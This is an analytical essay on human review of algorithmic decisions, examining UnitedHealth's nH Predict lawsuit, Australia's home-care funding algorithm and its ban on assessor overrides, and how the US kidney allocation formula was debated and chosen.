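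3. The doctor approves or refuses. Coordinators cannot refuse care themselves.

So even if the doctor never looks at the forecast, it can influence when a patient has to justify staying. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs daily skilled care that "as a practical matter" only such a facility can provide. A therapist can measure how far an 84-year-old walks, but someone still has to make a value judgment about how much risk of a fall at home is acceptable, and how many possibly unnecessary days to pay for to avoid sending one patient home too soon. Cost is a legitimate consideration, and UnitedHealth points out that Congress expected private plans to control Medicare spending. But the insurer gains when a stay ends early, while the patient bears most of the risk.

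### Targets, refusals and appeals

The news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. This is the best evidence that the forecast worked as a limit. UnitedHealth responded that the tool is only "a guide".

For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The goal would be a little looser if it applied to a coordinator's whole caseload. With 40 patients and forecasts of 20 days each, the coordinator could go over by 8 days, so one patient who needed 10 more days would exceed the limit unless somebody else left early. A coordinator can't improve the forecast and can only meet the goal by changing the stays, even though the insurer might want the two to match for innocent reasons, such as planning.

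Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) makes the stronger allegation that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from the forecast. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Nobody has tested either version at trial. Even if staff had a target, doctors could have ignored it, because the coordinators worked most directly with the forecast.

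A Senate subcommittee investigated three large insurers and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth had refused a growing share of requests for care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs quote the subcommittee's figures, which show the share rising from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' case.

The figures are weaker evidence about the software itself. They cover requests for approval before care starts, while Lokken lost his coverage during a stay. They also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs could not show the court that it does. The subcommittee reported a much steeper rise, roughly ninefold, for skilled nursing facilities, where the company does use it. But naviHealth brought its own staff, procedures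 and software, and any of these could have caused the rise.

The company also says that its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse a request before care started, and that coordinators have not used it in any part of reviewing such requests since May 2023. This implies that coordinators did use it in those reviews earlier, during the years the subcommittee studied.

The best-known number in the case, the model's alleged "90% error rate", is also the least reliable. It comes from Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Healthcare Dive explains that the 90% is the share of appealed refusals that the plaintiffs say were reversed. It is therefore weak evidence about the refusals nobody appealed, and it doesn't measure how many days the forecasts were off. Healthcare Dive traces the 0.2% to an analysis by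 KFF, a health policy organisation, of 2021 refusals in plans sold on the government's insurance marketplace, not Medicare Advantage.

Patients in Medicare Advantage appeal more often. Potter reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of these appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least about 10% of refusals were wrong. The share could be as high as about 98%, because nobody checked the 88% that were not appealed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of refusals that were wrong should be well below the success rate of appeals. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends records that the first reviewer did not have.

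These figures cover the whole industry, and UnitedHealth denies that they describe its own refusals. Still, when more than four in five appealed decisions are overturned, either the first review or the information the reviewers receive is flawed. An insurer also has little financial reason to fix the problem if most patients never appeal.

### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides state law on whether patients were entitled to more care. He let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on insurance claims, and patients could sue if software had made them instead. The case now depends on whether staff or software made those decisions. Several new laws are meant to settle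 this in advance.

This explains why the company does not blame its algorithm. Stanford's officials could say "our algorithm didn't work" and apologise, but UnitedHealth would lose its main defence if it said nH Predict had made a bad decision.

UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the software had replaced doctors in the cases of the patients who sued. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in March 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on the software's goals and expected benefits, on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and on the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce performance, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about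 this care, as well as documents from the internal AI Review Board that oversaw nH Predict. It does not have to produce the source code or the data behind the tool.

These documents could also show why UnitedHealth bought a company that manages the length of patients' stays. Saving money is enough to explain the purchase, and nothing public suggests that UnitedHealth also wanted something to blame.

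In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review by professionals. With overpayment as the measure of harm, a court would not have to work out how many days of care each patient needed. If the new defence succeeds, though, the plaintiffs may have to rely on other measures.

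The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set the trial-ready date as December 2027. In September the court postponed an earlier deadline by a month and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines, so the schedule may be delayed. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict or a doctor decided to end anyone's care.

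### Blame for the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having had only limited control over what it did. She named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but she points out that the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

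One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when they most needed that practice. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed and bought the automation.

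NaviHealth's employees may be in the same position, depending on whose account of their work is true. The company says its doctors have full control, in which case it is fair to hold them responsible. The plaintiffs say the doctor's signature makes the forecast look like a medical judgment. Coordinators may be worse off than the doctors, because they miss their target if they approve too many days and may have to face the family if they approve too few.

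The plaintiffs sued three companies and no individual doctor or nurse, so the lawsuit has not put the blame on these employees. A company usually has to pay for harm its staff cause at work. Moral crumple zones matter more outside court, where a family may blame the person whose name is on the letter, or inside a company, where managers may respond to a scandal by retraining the reviewers without changing the target. In the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave an employee more of the responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI, which suggests that people are ready to blame employees in this way.

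Unlike software, employees can testify. The court ordered UnitedHealth to identify more of the staff involved in ending patients' cover than the doctors who reviewed the plaintiffs' cases. If a nurse testifies that the target left her no choice, blame will move back up to management, as it moved up when Denmark's railway publicly fought its minister. Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that complaints such as "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" are useful clues that an organisation has taken authority away from its staff. But an employee who freely made a bad decision has good reason to make the same complaint.

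### Does a human signature make the system safer?

Many policies on algorithms require human sign-off, on the theory that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They do not reliably tell good advice from bad, so they follow some bad advice and override some good advice.

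Green's second argument is that the requirement can make things worse. A government might hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone, but feel able to use it if an official has to approve each result. If the official catches few errors, the rule has made the algorithm acceptable without making it safe. The rule also lets the government blame the official. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to defend that evidence in public.

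He was writing about governments, but UnitedHealth's promise that doctors decide could have a similar effect. It reassures customers even if a doctor spends only a few seconds on a case. Potter reports that Cigna, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system that allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors approved every refusal without reading the files.

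More recent experiments mostly support Green's first argument. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers added errors to the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the other half. Nobody worked without advice, so part of the gap may be due to good advice raising the second group's scores.

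In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. When participants had to correct any mistake they reported, they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Paying them for accuracy made no consistent difference. An insurer could create the same problem by making reviewers write a long justification whenever they approve more days of care than the AI predicted.

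### When reviewers really decide

The best reply to Green is that these experiments tested people under poor conditions, and that reviewers with time, information and freedom to disagree can make real decisions. A doctor who phones the facility may learn that the patient's daughter, listed in the records as a carer, has just gone into hospital. A forecast based on age and diagnosis could not include that. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail judges, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did not. Good human review therefore seems possible, though a rule that only requires a signature will not produce it.

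UnitedHealth's account of its doctors includes some of these conditions. New Medical Directors train for eight to twelve weeks under specialists. They review each patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria, and the company says they do so without relying on the forecast. The rule that a coordinator may approve care but not refuse it also favours the patient, at least as written.

How much time the doctors have for each case is harder to judge because the number of referrals is not public. UnitedHealth Group reports that naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 Medical Directors. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a doctor would get about 12 and could spend 39 minutes on each in an eight-hour day. With three referrals per coordinator, that falls to 13 minutes. Both estimates assume the doctors only review cases, but they have other work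 too.

How free staff are to disagree with an algorithm depends on what happens to them when they do. Assessors lost the power to override Australia's home-care funding algorithm, but a performance target can also deter staff from using a power they still have. If a coordinator can approve ten extra days but knows that doing so will count against her at her next evaluation, her freedom to approve them is mainly formal.

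Several kinds of record would help to show which sort of reviewers UnitedHealth had:

| Record | If reviewers decided | If they mostly signed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers to referred cases | Many approvals of more days | Almost only refusals |
| Time spent on each case | Longer for complicated patients | Short, and much the same for everyone |
| What the doctor saw first | The patient's clinical notes | The forecast |
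| Staff evaluations | No penalty for exceeding the forecast | Warnings or lower pay for exceeding it |
| Response to lost appeals | Changes in how doctors review | The same refusals again |

No single row would be conclusive. Doctors might refuse nearly every case referred to them because coordinators had already approved all the deserving ones. Coordinators also use the forecast to schedule reviews, so a cluster of refusals around the forecast date wouldn't prove much either.

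A better test would compare patients whose notes look alike on the day of the review but whose forecasts differed. Suppose two groups can both walk 20 metres with a frame on day 15, but the software had predicted 14 days for one group and 20 for the other. If doctors refuse the first group much more often, the forecast is probably influencing them, even if they never mention it. Researchers would need to check that the notes contain everything relevant, since the software might have picked up a difference in the patients' health that the notes leave out.

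UnitedHealth could have routinely produced much of this evidence by asking doctors to write down their decisions before they saw any forecast, then recording how often the decisions and forecasts disagreed. That would protect patients from bad forecasts, and protect doctors who had decided carefully from the suspicion that they had simply approved the forecast.

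## Australia's home-care funding algorithm

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to demand money back from people on welfare. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported no income and drawn benefits. The scheme treated those benefits as a debt. It was unlawful, and a royal commission reported on it in 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the commission recommended a way to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, public access to the rules and algorithms, and a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The National Anti-Corruption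 Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* followed in 2026.

By then Australians were arguing about another automated system, which determines how much help older people get at home. The day before it began, the government told its assessors in writing that they could not depart from its results, whereas UnitedHealth maintains that its staff are free to depart from their software's forecast.

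### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The Support at Home programme has provided ongoing home care at eight funding levels since 1 November 2025. An assessor meets the older person, usually at home, and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire with 11 clinical tests to use where needed. One algorithm calculates the funding level from the answers, and another calculates how urgently the person should get the money. An official called an assessment delegate then checks the answers and signs the decision.

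ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national audit office, describes the algorithm for funding levels as rules-based. It applies fixed criteria and does not go on learning from new cases. It has three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law:

1. what the person can and cannot do;
2. how far the person already gets the help they need;
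3. "compounding factors" that make a case more complicated than others with the same abilities and the same help.

The layer for compounding factors uses regression equations, which are formulas with weights that statisticians estimate from past cases.

Two fictional neighbours, Edith and Frank, both need help with washing and shopping. Edith lives alone, while Frank's 80-year-old wife does everything for him. The real criteria are more complicated than a sum of points, but a sum shows how the layers can work together.

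| | Edith | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Needs, from what they cannot do | 60 | 60 |
| Deduction for help they already get | 0 | −30 |
| Compounding factors | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 40 |

Suppose level 3 starts at 40 points, level 4 at 50 and level 5 at 60. Edith gets level 5 and Frank gets level 3. If the deduction for a spouse's help were half as large, Frank would have 55 points and get level 4.

Deciding how much a wife's unpaid work should reduce her husband's funding is a value judgment about what families owe each other and what the public owes them, which no clinical test can settle. Whoever wrote the criteria made that judgment for everyone. An assessor who sees that Frank's wife is exhausted can record it if the form has a suitable question, but cannot move Frank to level 4.

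### Instructions on the eve of the launch

Version 8.1 of the assessors' manual, released on 31 October 2025, limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to change anyone's ongoing home-support level, for example by moving a person from level 3 to level 4. The department listed this restriction among the main changes since version 8.

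The department also wrote talking points for phone calls to every assessment organisation. Callers would ask how staff were feeling, acknowledge the pressure they were under, and then explain the change. Whenever an assessor recommended ongoing home support, the algorithm's result "must be accepted by the assessor".

The talking points came with a list of prepared answers. One question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone would know the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the form. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests.

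The software kept its override function because assessors still needed it for the short-term programmes. Anyone who used it had to give a reason. From 1 November the department planned to check regularly for overrides outside the new limits and raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. But the organisations had good reason to comply, because they hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the ANAO.

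In March 2026 Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, said any suggestion that the government had removed an override was based on "misunderstanding" (HelloCare, 2026). He may have meant that the Support at Home levels were new, so there was no existing power to override them. But his department had expected assessors to see the change as a removal, and had prepared an answer.

### A legal reason, and who wrote the law

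The department gave a legal reason for the instruction. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act requires delegates to decide funding levels by the criteria and methods in the Aged Care Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each level. The department argued that if a person's answers meet the criteria for level 3, nobody can recommend or approve level 4 instead.

In *Senate Speech*, from March 2026, opposition senator Paul Scarr disputed this. He pointed out that section 81-10 does not mention overrides, and said the committee that scrutinises such rules, of which he is a member, had seen no suggestion that guidelines would forbid them. The first point is weak, because a law that sets a speed limit of 50 need not add that drivers may not choose 60. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also concluded in October 2026 that the law gave assessors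 no authority to replace the result.

However, the legal reason explains only why officials wrote the instruction, not why the law left no room for judgement. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) of 4 June, Rae attributed the laws to "essentially the Parliament of Australia". But the criteria are in the Rules, which the government makes under powers parliament has given it. In the same interview, he discussed a change to the Rules that would give people with motor neurone disease urgent priority. The government could therefore revise the criteria itself, and if a general override needed a new Act, it could propose one.

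The Rules omitted part of the method. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that the Rules described the layers for abilities and existing help, but not the regression equations for compounding factors. A family with the Rules and a copy of the assessor's answers therefore could not have worked out the funding level.

Discussing the royal commission's recommendation on publishing algorithms, the official thought that independent experts could examine this one because "it is not a black box model". So at least one person in the department knew before the launch that outside scrutiny was possible. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year later. According to the email, the formula for funding residential care followed the same approach, which suggests that the delay, though it looks bad, came more from habit than from a special wish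 to hide these equations.

Around the same time, officials were testing their draft guidance against a list of difficult scenarios. One official worried that some of the draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out the scenarios and most of the discussion before releasing the emails.

### A trial that left the final decision open

The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that, in its first year, would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It advised that such systems run for a while without affecting anyone's funding.

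Taylor Fry excluded from its review the question of whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It described the possibility of leaving the final decision with a person as a limitation of its opinion. At that point, the department expected more testing to help determine how much power people would keep.

The review also noted that assessors had seldom used some of the tests. They used the scales for incontinence and depression in under 3% of the 22,002 cases each, probably because few people met the conditions for taking them. The trial therefore gave less evidence about people with these problems. Assessors also did few memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

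The department later collected much more data. It told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm, EconoTimes reports. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department's talking points accurately stated the number of trial assessments, but the review of those assessments does not support forbidding overrides.

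### Hundreds of complaints and few reviews

By April 2026 the tool had attracted hundreds of complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* describes the case of John Wilson, a 91-year-old recently diagnosed with sepsis. The system ranked him as a low priority, and he died before he received any funding.

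In his speech, Scarr quoted a Guardian report about an 83-year-old man who could hardly move and had constant back pain. His 77-year-old wife did all the everyday tasks, yet the assessment gave him no home support. "The assessor was surprised and disappointed," she told the newspaper. The algorithm may have counted her work as help he already had, though other criteria could also explain the result.

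Lynda Henderson, who helped develop the tool, told the Guardian that the problem was a "ridiculously simplistic scoring algorithm" and that the government's worst decision was to stop assessors from overriding it. She did not object to the tool's questions. In a HelloCare opinion article (2026), a member of the working group behind the tool said the group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

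In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's second *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), on 2 July, Rae defended the system by saying that the country had completed 260,000 assessments between September and March and that only half of one per cent had led to a request for review. That is about 1,300 requests. As with the insurer's refusals that nobody appealed, the low number is weak evidence of how many results were wrong. Rae said the review process took 90 days, a long wait for someone aged 91, and people had to request a review in writing within 28 days.

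A reviewer can correct a wrong answer, such as an assessor's record that a man could climb stairs when he couldn't. The review is also less suited to cases where every answer is right but the funding level still makes no sense. Rae accepted that the tool did not "neatly capture" some people's needs, and said that those people needed a different route.

### The Senate votes for an override

In June 2026 the government announced temporary priority for people with motor neurone disease and a three-month review of how the tool ranks urgency. The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade publication, confirmed that the review would not cover human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, then prepared a bill to restore human oversight.

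The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with support from the conservative Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). As Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes it, the bill would make three changes:

- qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed that the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority;
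- decision notices would have to be more transparent;
- anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could get a backdated reassessment.

Ageing Australia, which had given the government more than 150 examples of what it considered incorrect results, wanted people to have the final say.

The government tried to preempt the vote by promising its own solution. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the government would work out the details over the winter. Rae proposed that a delegate who thought a result was wrong could refer the case to the Secretary, the department's top official, who could then use discretion. He expected this to happen in very few cases.

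The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, which Labor controls, and Labor had opposed it in the Senate. On 26 October, the Ombudsman reported that the law still did not let assessors replace a result, a power they had previously held.

The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with either of the Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions. The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official had written that it was not one. They can both be right, because an expert with the equations could follow them, while a member of the public did not have enough information to try. The Ombudsman welcomed the material the department published in October, but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

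The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. It still recommended that parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan for complex cases.

In November a Senate committee also called for an immediate law change to let assessors override the algorithm. Its interim report found that flawed scoring caused severe delays in care and drove up costs, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The Senate had already voted for an override, so the recommendation was expected, but the Australian Human Rights Commission had also called human oversight essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated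 aged care assessments* (2026).

The government expects to open its review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

### The case for one rule for everyone

The government's main argument is that people with equal needs should get equal help, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The department adds that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules are a way to share it fairly.

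Suppose two organisations each assess 100 people with the same needs, and the algorithm gives everyone 10 hours of help a week. The budget covers only these 2,000 hours. Assessors at one organisation raise 30 people to 14 hours, while those at the other raise only 5. Together they have promised 2,140 hours. The extra 140 hours would have covered 14 more people at the usual rate, so 14 people have to wait longer because some assessors are more generous than others. Nobody will blame the generous assessors, because those 14 people will never know why they waited. The Senate's bill would add to this pressure on the budget, since it lets assessors correct results that are too low but apparently not those that are too high.

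This is a serious argument, but the example assumes that the algorithm was right about all 200 people. If 10 people in each group have a need that the questions miss, forbidding overrides leaves 20 people with too little help. People who give the same answers get the same funding, even when their needs differ. Neither the government nor its critics have shown whether overrides would do more good than harm. That depends on how often the algorithm is wrong, and on whether assessors would do better than the bail judges who mostly made things worse when they overrode an algorithm.

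The department also had a milder way to protect consistency. It already planned to monitor overrides, so it could have allowed them and questioned any organisation that raised levels unusually often. Sending exceptions to the Secretary would be more consistent, because one office would decide them all. But Rae conceded that this would make some people wait longer, and the office might struggle if exceptions proved common.

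Rae also credits the new system with shorter waits. People once waited up to 10 months for an assessment, and by June 2026 the median wait was under a month. This is a benefit if the new system caused it, but it does little to justify the ban on overrides, because the visit and paperwork are already done by the time an assessor disagrees with a result. Wilson's family also found that completing the assessment did not mean getting help in time.

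### Law, money or blame

None of the released papers mentions avoiding blame as a reason. An internal email of 14 October 2025 made the legal argument before the launch and the complaints that followed, when officials had less need of an excuse. The Ombudsman later interpreted the law the same way.

Forbidding overrides is also an odd way to avoid blame. If assessors could change a result, the government could answer each complaint by saying that a trained professional had reviewed the case and kept the result, much as UnitedHealth says of its doctors. Because they can't, an assessor can tell the family that she disagrees with the result but has no power to change it. The wife of the 83-year-old man blamed "a terrible system that overrides human and professional judgments", not her assessor.

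Politicians have not blamed only the algorithm either. Wallace (2026), in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*, attacked a "soulless computer algorithm", but The Greens call it "Labor's aged care algorithm". If ministers hoped a formula would protect them from blame, it has not worked well.

A wish to control spending explains the ban at least as well as a wish to avoid blame. Rae said in June that the change had "not been based on any financial savings". Even if that is true, money could still matter, because a government can forecast its costs more reliably when assessors cannot raise funding levels in individual cases. Taylor Fry listed budget estimates among the planned uses of the trial data. The plan to send exceptions to the Secretary also fits this explanation, since it would keep exceptions under the department's control.

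Still, the ban on overrides could protect the government from criticism. Each override would have recorded the opinion of someone trained to assess older people that the algorithm was wrong. If assessors had changed 15% of the results, critics could have quoted that damaging figure. Without overrides, Rae could quote the half of one per cent who asked for a review. No released document shows that anyone thought of this beforehand.

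Rae's public answers also fit a wish to avoid blame. In the June interview, the presenter asked him several times whether a person could override the result. He talked about the assessor, the delegate, the reviewer and the law, but never simply said no. He also called the assessor's work the "subjective" part and the application of the rules the "objective" part. A computer can apply the 30-point deduction for Frank's wife's help without bias, but the choice of 30 is not objective. Presenting it as objective credits the process with neutrality it lacks, which is one of Rubel, Castro and Pham's conditions for agency laundering. Leaving the equations unpublished for almost a year made it harder to see what the government had chosen, which comes close to meeting another condition.

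However, a government can launder its agency without planning to. Rae gave these answers after the complaints had begun. Like Johnson's remark about a mutant algorithm, they are better evidence of how a politician defends a system than of why the government designed it that way. The law and the wish to control spending are enough to explain the ban, so blame avoidance is a possible but unproven motive.

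The redacted emails might change that. The department withheld most of their contents under exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation. Agencies use these exemptions routinely, so the redactions alone are not suspicious. Officials may have discussed who would be held responsible for thousands of disputed overrides, or they may only have looked unsuccessfully for a way around section 81-10.

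## US kidney allocation: choosing the weights in public

Americans who need a kidney can look up every weight in the formula that ranks them and read about the formulas its designers rejected. Australian families, by contrast, waited almost a year for the government to publish information about the algorithm behind their relatives' home-care funding. The value judgments in kidney allocation are at least as hard, but patients, surgeons and officials argued about them in public for more than ten years before the new formula took effect in December 2014.

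In July 2012, 92,696 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, and only about 11,000 a year received one from a deceased donor. These figures come from the *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules for sharing organs. Doctors can rule out some patients for a given kidney, for instance because of blood type, but many others could benefit from it. A 30-year-old would probably gain the most years of life, a 65-year-old may have waited longest, and someone whose immune system would reject almost any other donor's kidney may never get another chance.

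An early attempt to make such choices openly went badly. In the 1960s, the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner could keep people with kidney failure alive by cleaning their blood with dialysis machines, but he had only four. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and a committee of local lay people chose among those patients. The public was outraged, partly because the committee seemed to favour men with families to support, and the committee shut down.

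A number can spare decision-makers that kind of anger. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, the scholar David Robinson calls such numbers a "moral anesthetic" because a higher allocation score sounds more neutral than an opinion about whose life to save. He also thinks they can be useful, since somebody has to choose and no choice will satisfy everyone. His *Voices in the Code* draws on interviews and unpublished archives to tell how the kidney formula came about.

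### From life-years to a compromise

Before 2014, patients moved up the list mainly by waiting, which looked fair but wasted many years of life. In *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, Eidelson (2013) describes how older recipients in poor health often gained only a few years, while younger ones outlived kidneys from older donors and needed another transplant. OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003. A year later it asked for a study of ranking patients by "life years from transplant" (LYFT), the extra years each could expect from a particular kidney compared with staying on dialysis.

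Hundreds of people discussed the idea at a hotel in Dallas in February 2007. In a talk about the reform, Robinson describes how Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the ranking would punish him for having looked after himself well enough not to need a kidney when he was young. Simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the system but does not run it, supported his concern. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have tripled, and the share going to people over 50 would have fallen by about half.

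Robinson says that OPTN abandoned a ranking based purely on benefit after this meeting, but LYFT remained under consideration for some time. In *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), OPTN asked for comments on a plan that combined LYFT with time on dialysis. Freeman, Matas and colleagues responded for the transplant surgeons in *Moving kidney allocation forward*, saying that the plan had some advantages but that there was no clear agreement on its use of LYFT. Hospitals also complained that a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so they would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date.

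The committee then considered a 2011 plan to give 80% of kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. According to KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, the committee's chair, John Friedewald, said the Department of Justice had warned that this might be illegal age discrimination, "so we dropped it". The final proposal gave the best 20% of kidneys first to the patients likely to live longest and allocated the rest mainly by waiting time.

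A presentation by the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit organisation that ran the system, compared the main options in a single table (UNOS (2012)):

| Rule | Life-years gained per year | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
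| Longevity matching (chosen) | 8,380 | 52% |

The board had the same table when it considered the proposal in June 2013. Its members could see that longevity matching would give up about two thirds of the life-years expected from LYFT, and that people over 50 would get 52% of the kidneys instead of 29%. They could hardly blame the formula for this choice afterwards. However, the table did not include their main reason for rejecting age matching, which was legal advice. Age matching was expected to yield 5,664 more life-years than the chosen rule, with only a moderately smaller share of kidneys for people over 50.

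Outsiders can also use the figures published in the proposal to question the headline gain of 8,380 years of life. OPTN multiplied the median lifespan after a transplant by the number of recipients, which gives 12.73 × 11,365 under the new rules and 11.82 × 11,531 under the old ones. This counts all the years people live after a transplant, including those they could have lived on dialysis. OPTN also published the median number of extra years compared with staying on the waiting list, 5.27 under the new rules and 5.01 under the old. Multiplying these by the same numbers of recipients gives a gain of only about 2,100 years. Multiplying a median is a rough method in either case, but the gain is about four times as large when all years are counted instead of only the extra ones.

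### Two patients and two kidneys

The formula uses one score for the kidney and another for the patient. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) ranks kidneys by risk of failure, so a KDPI of 15% means that only about 15% of recent donors had better kidneys. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score ranks adult patients, with lower scores for those expected to live longer after a transplant.

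OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the full equation, which uses only age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. For someone over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, it reduces to

raw score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1).

OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table*, from April 2025, converts the raw score into a percentage by comparing it with the scores of everyone on the list. Nadia and Walter are fictional patients who have the same blood type and are listed at hospitals near the donor. Neither has diabetes, an earlier transplant or an immune system that makes a matching kidney hard to find.

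| | Nadia, 38 | Walter, 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Years on dialysis | 2 | 6 |
| Raw score from age | 0.611 | 1.692 |
| Raw score from dialysis | 0.346 | 0.613 |
| Total raw score | 0.957 | 2.305 |
| EPTS score | 9% | 56% |
| Points for waiting | 2 | 6 |
| Kidney with a KDPI of 15% | Ahead of Walter | Behind Nadia |
| Kidney with a KDPI of 50% | Behind Walter | Ahead of Nadia |

Nadia is ahead for the better kidney because her EPTS score is within the top 20%. For the other kidney, EPTS does not count, and Walter's four extra years of waiting put him ahead. If Nadia had diabetes, her score would be 34% and she would lose her priority for the best kidneys.

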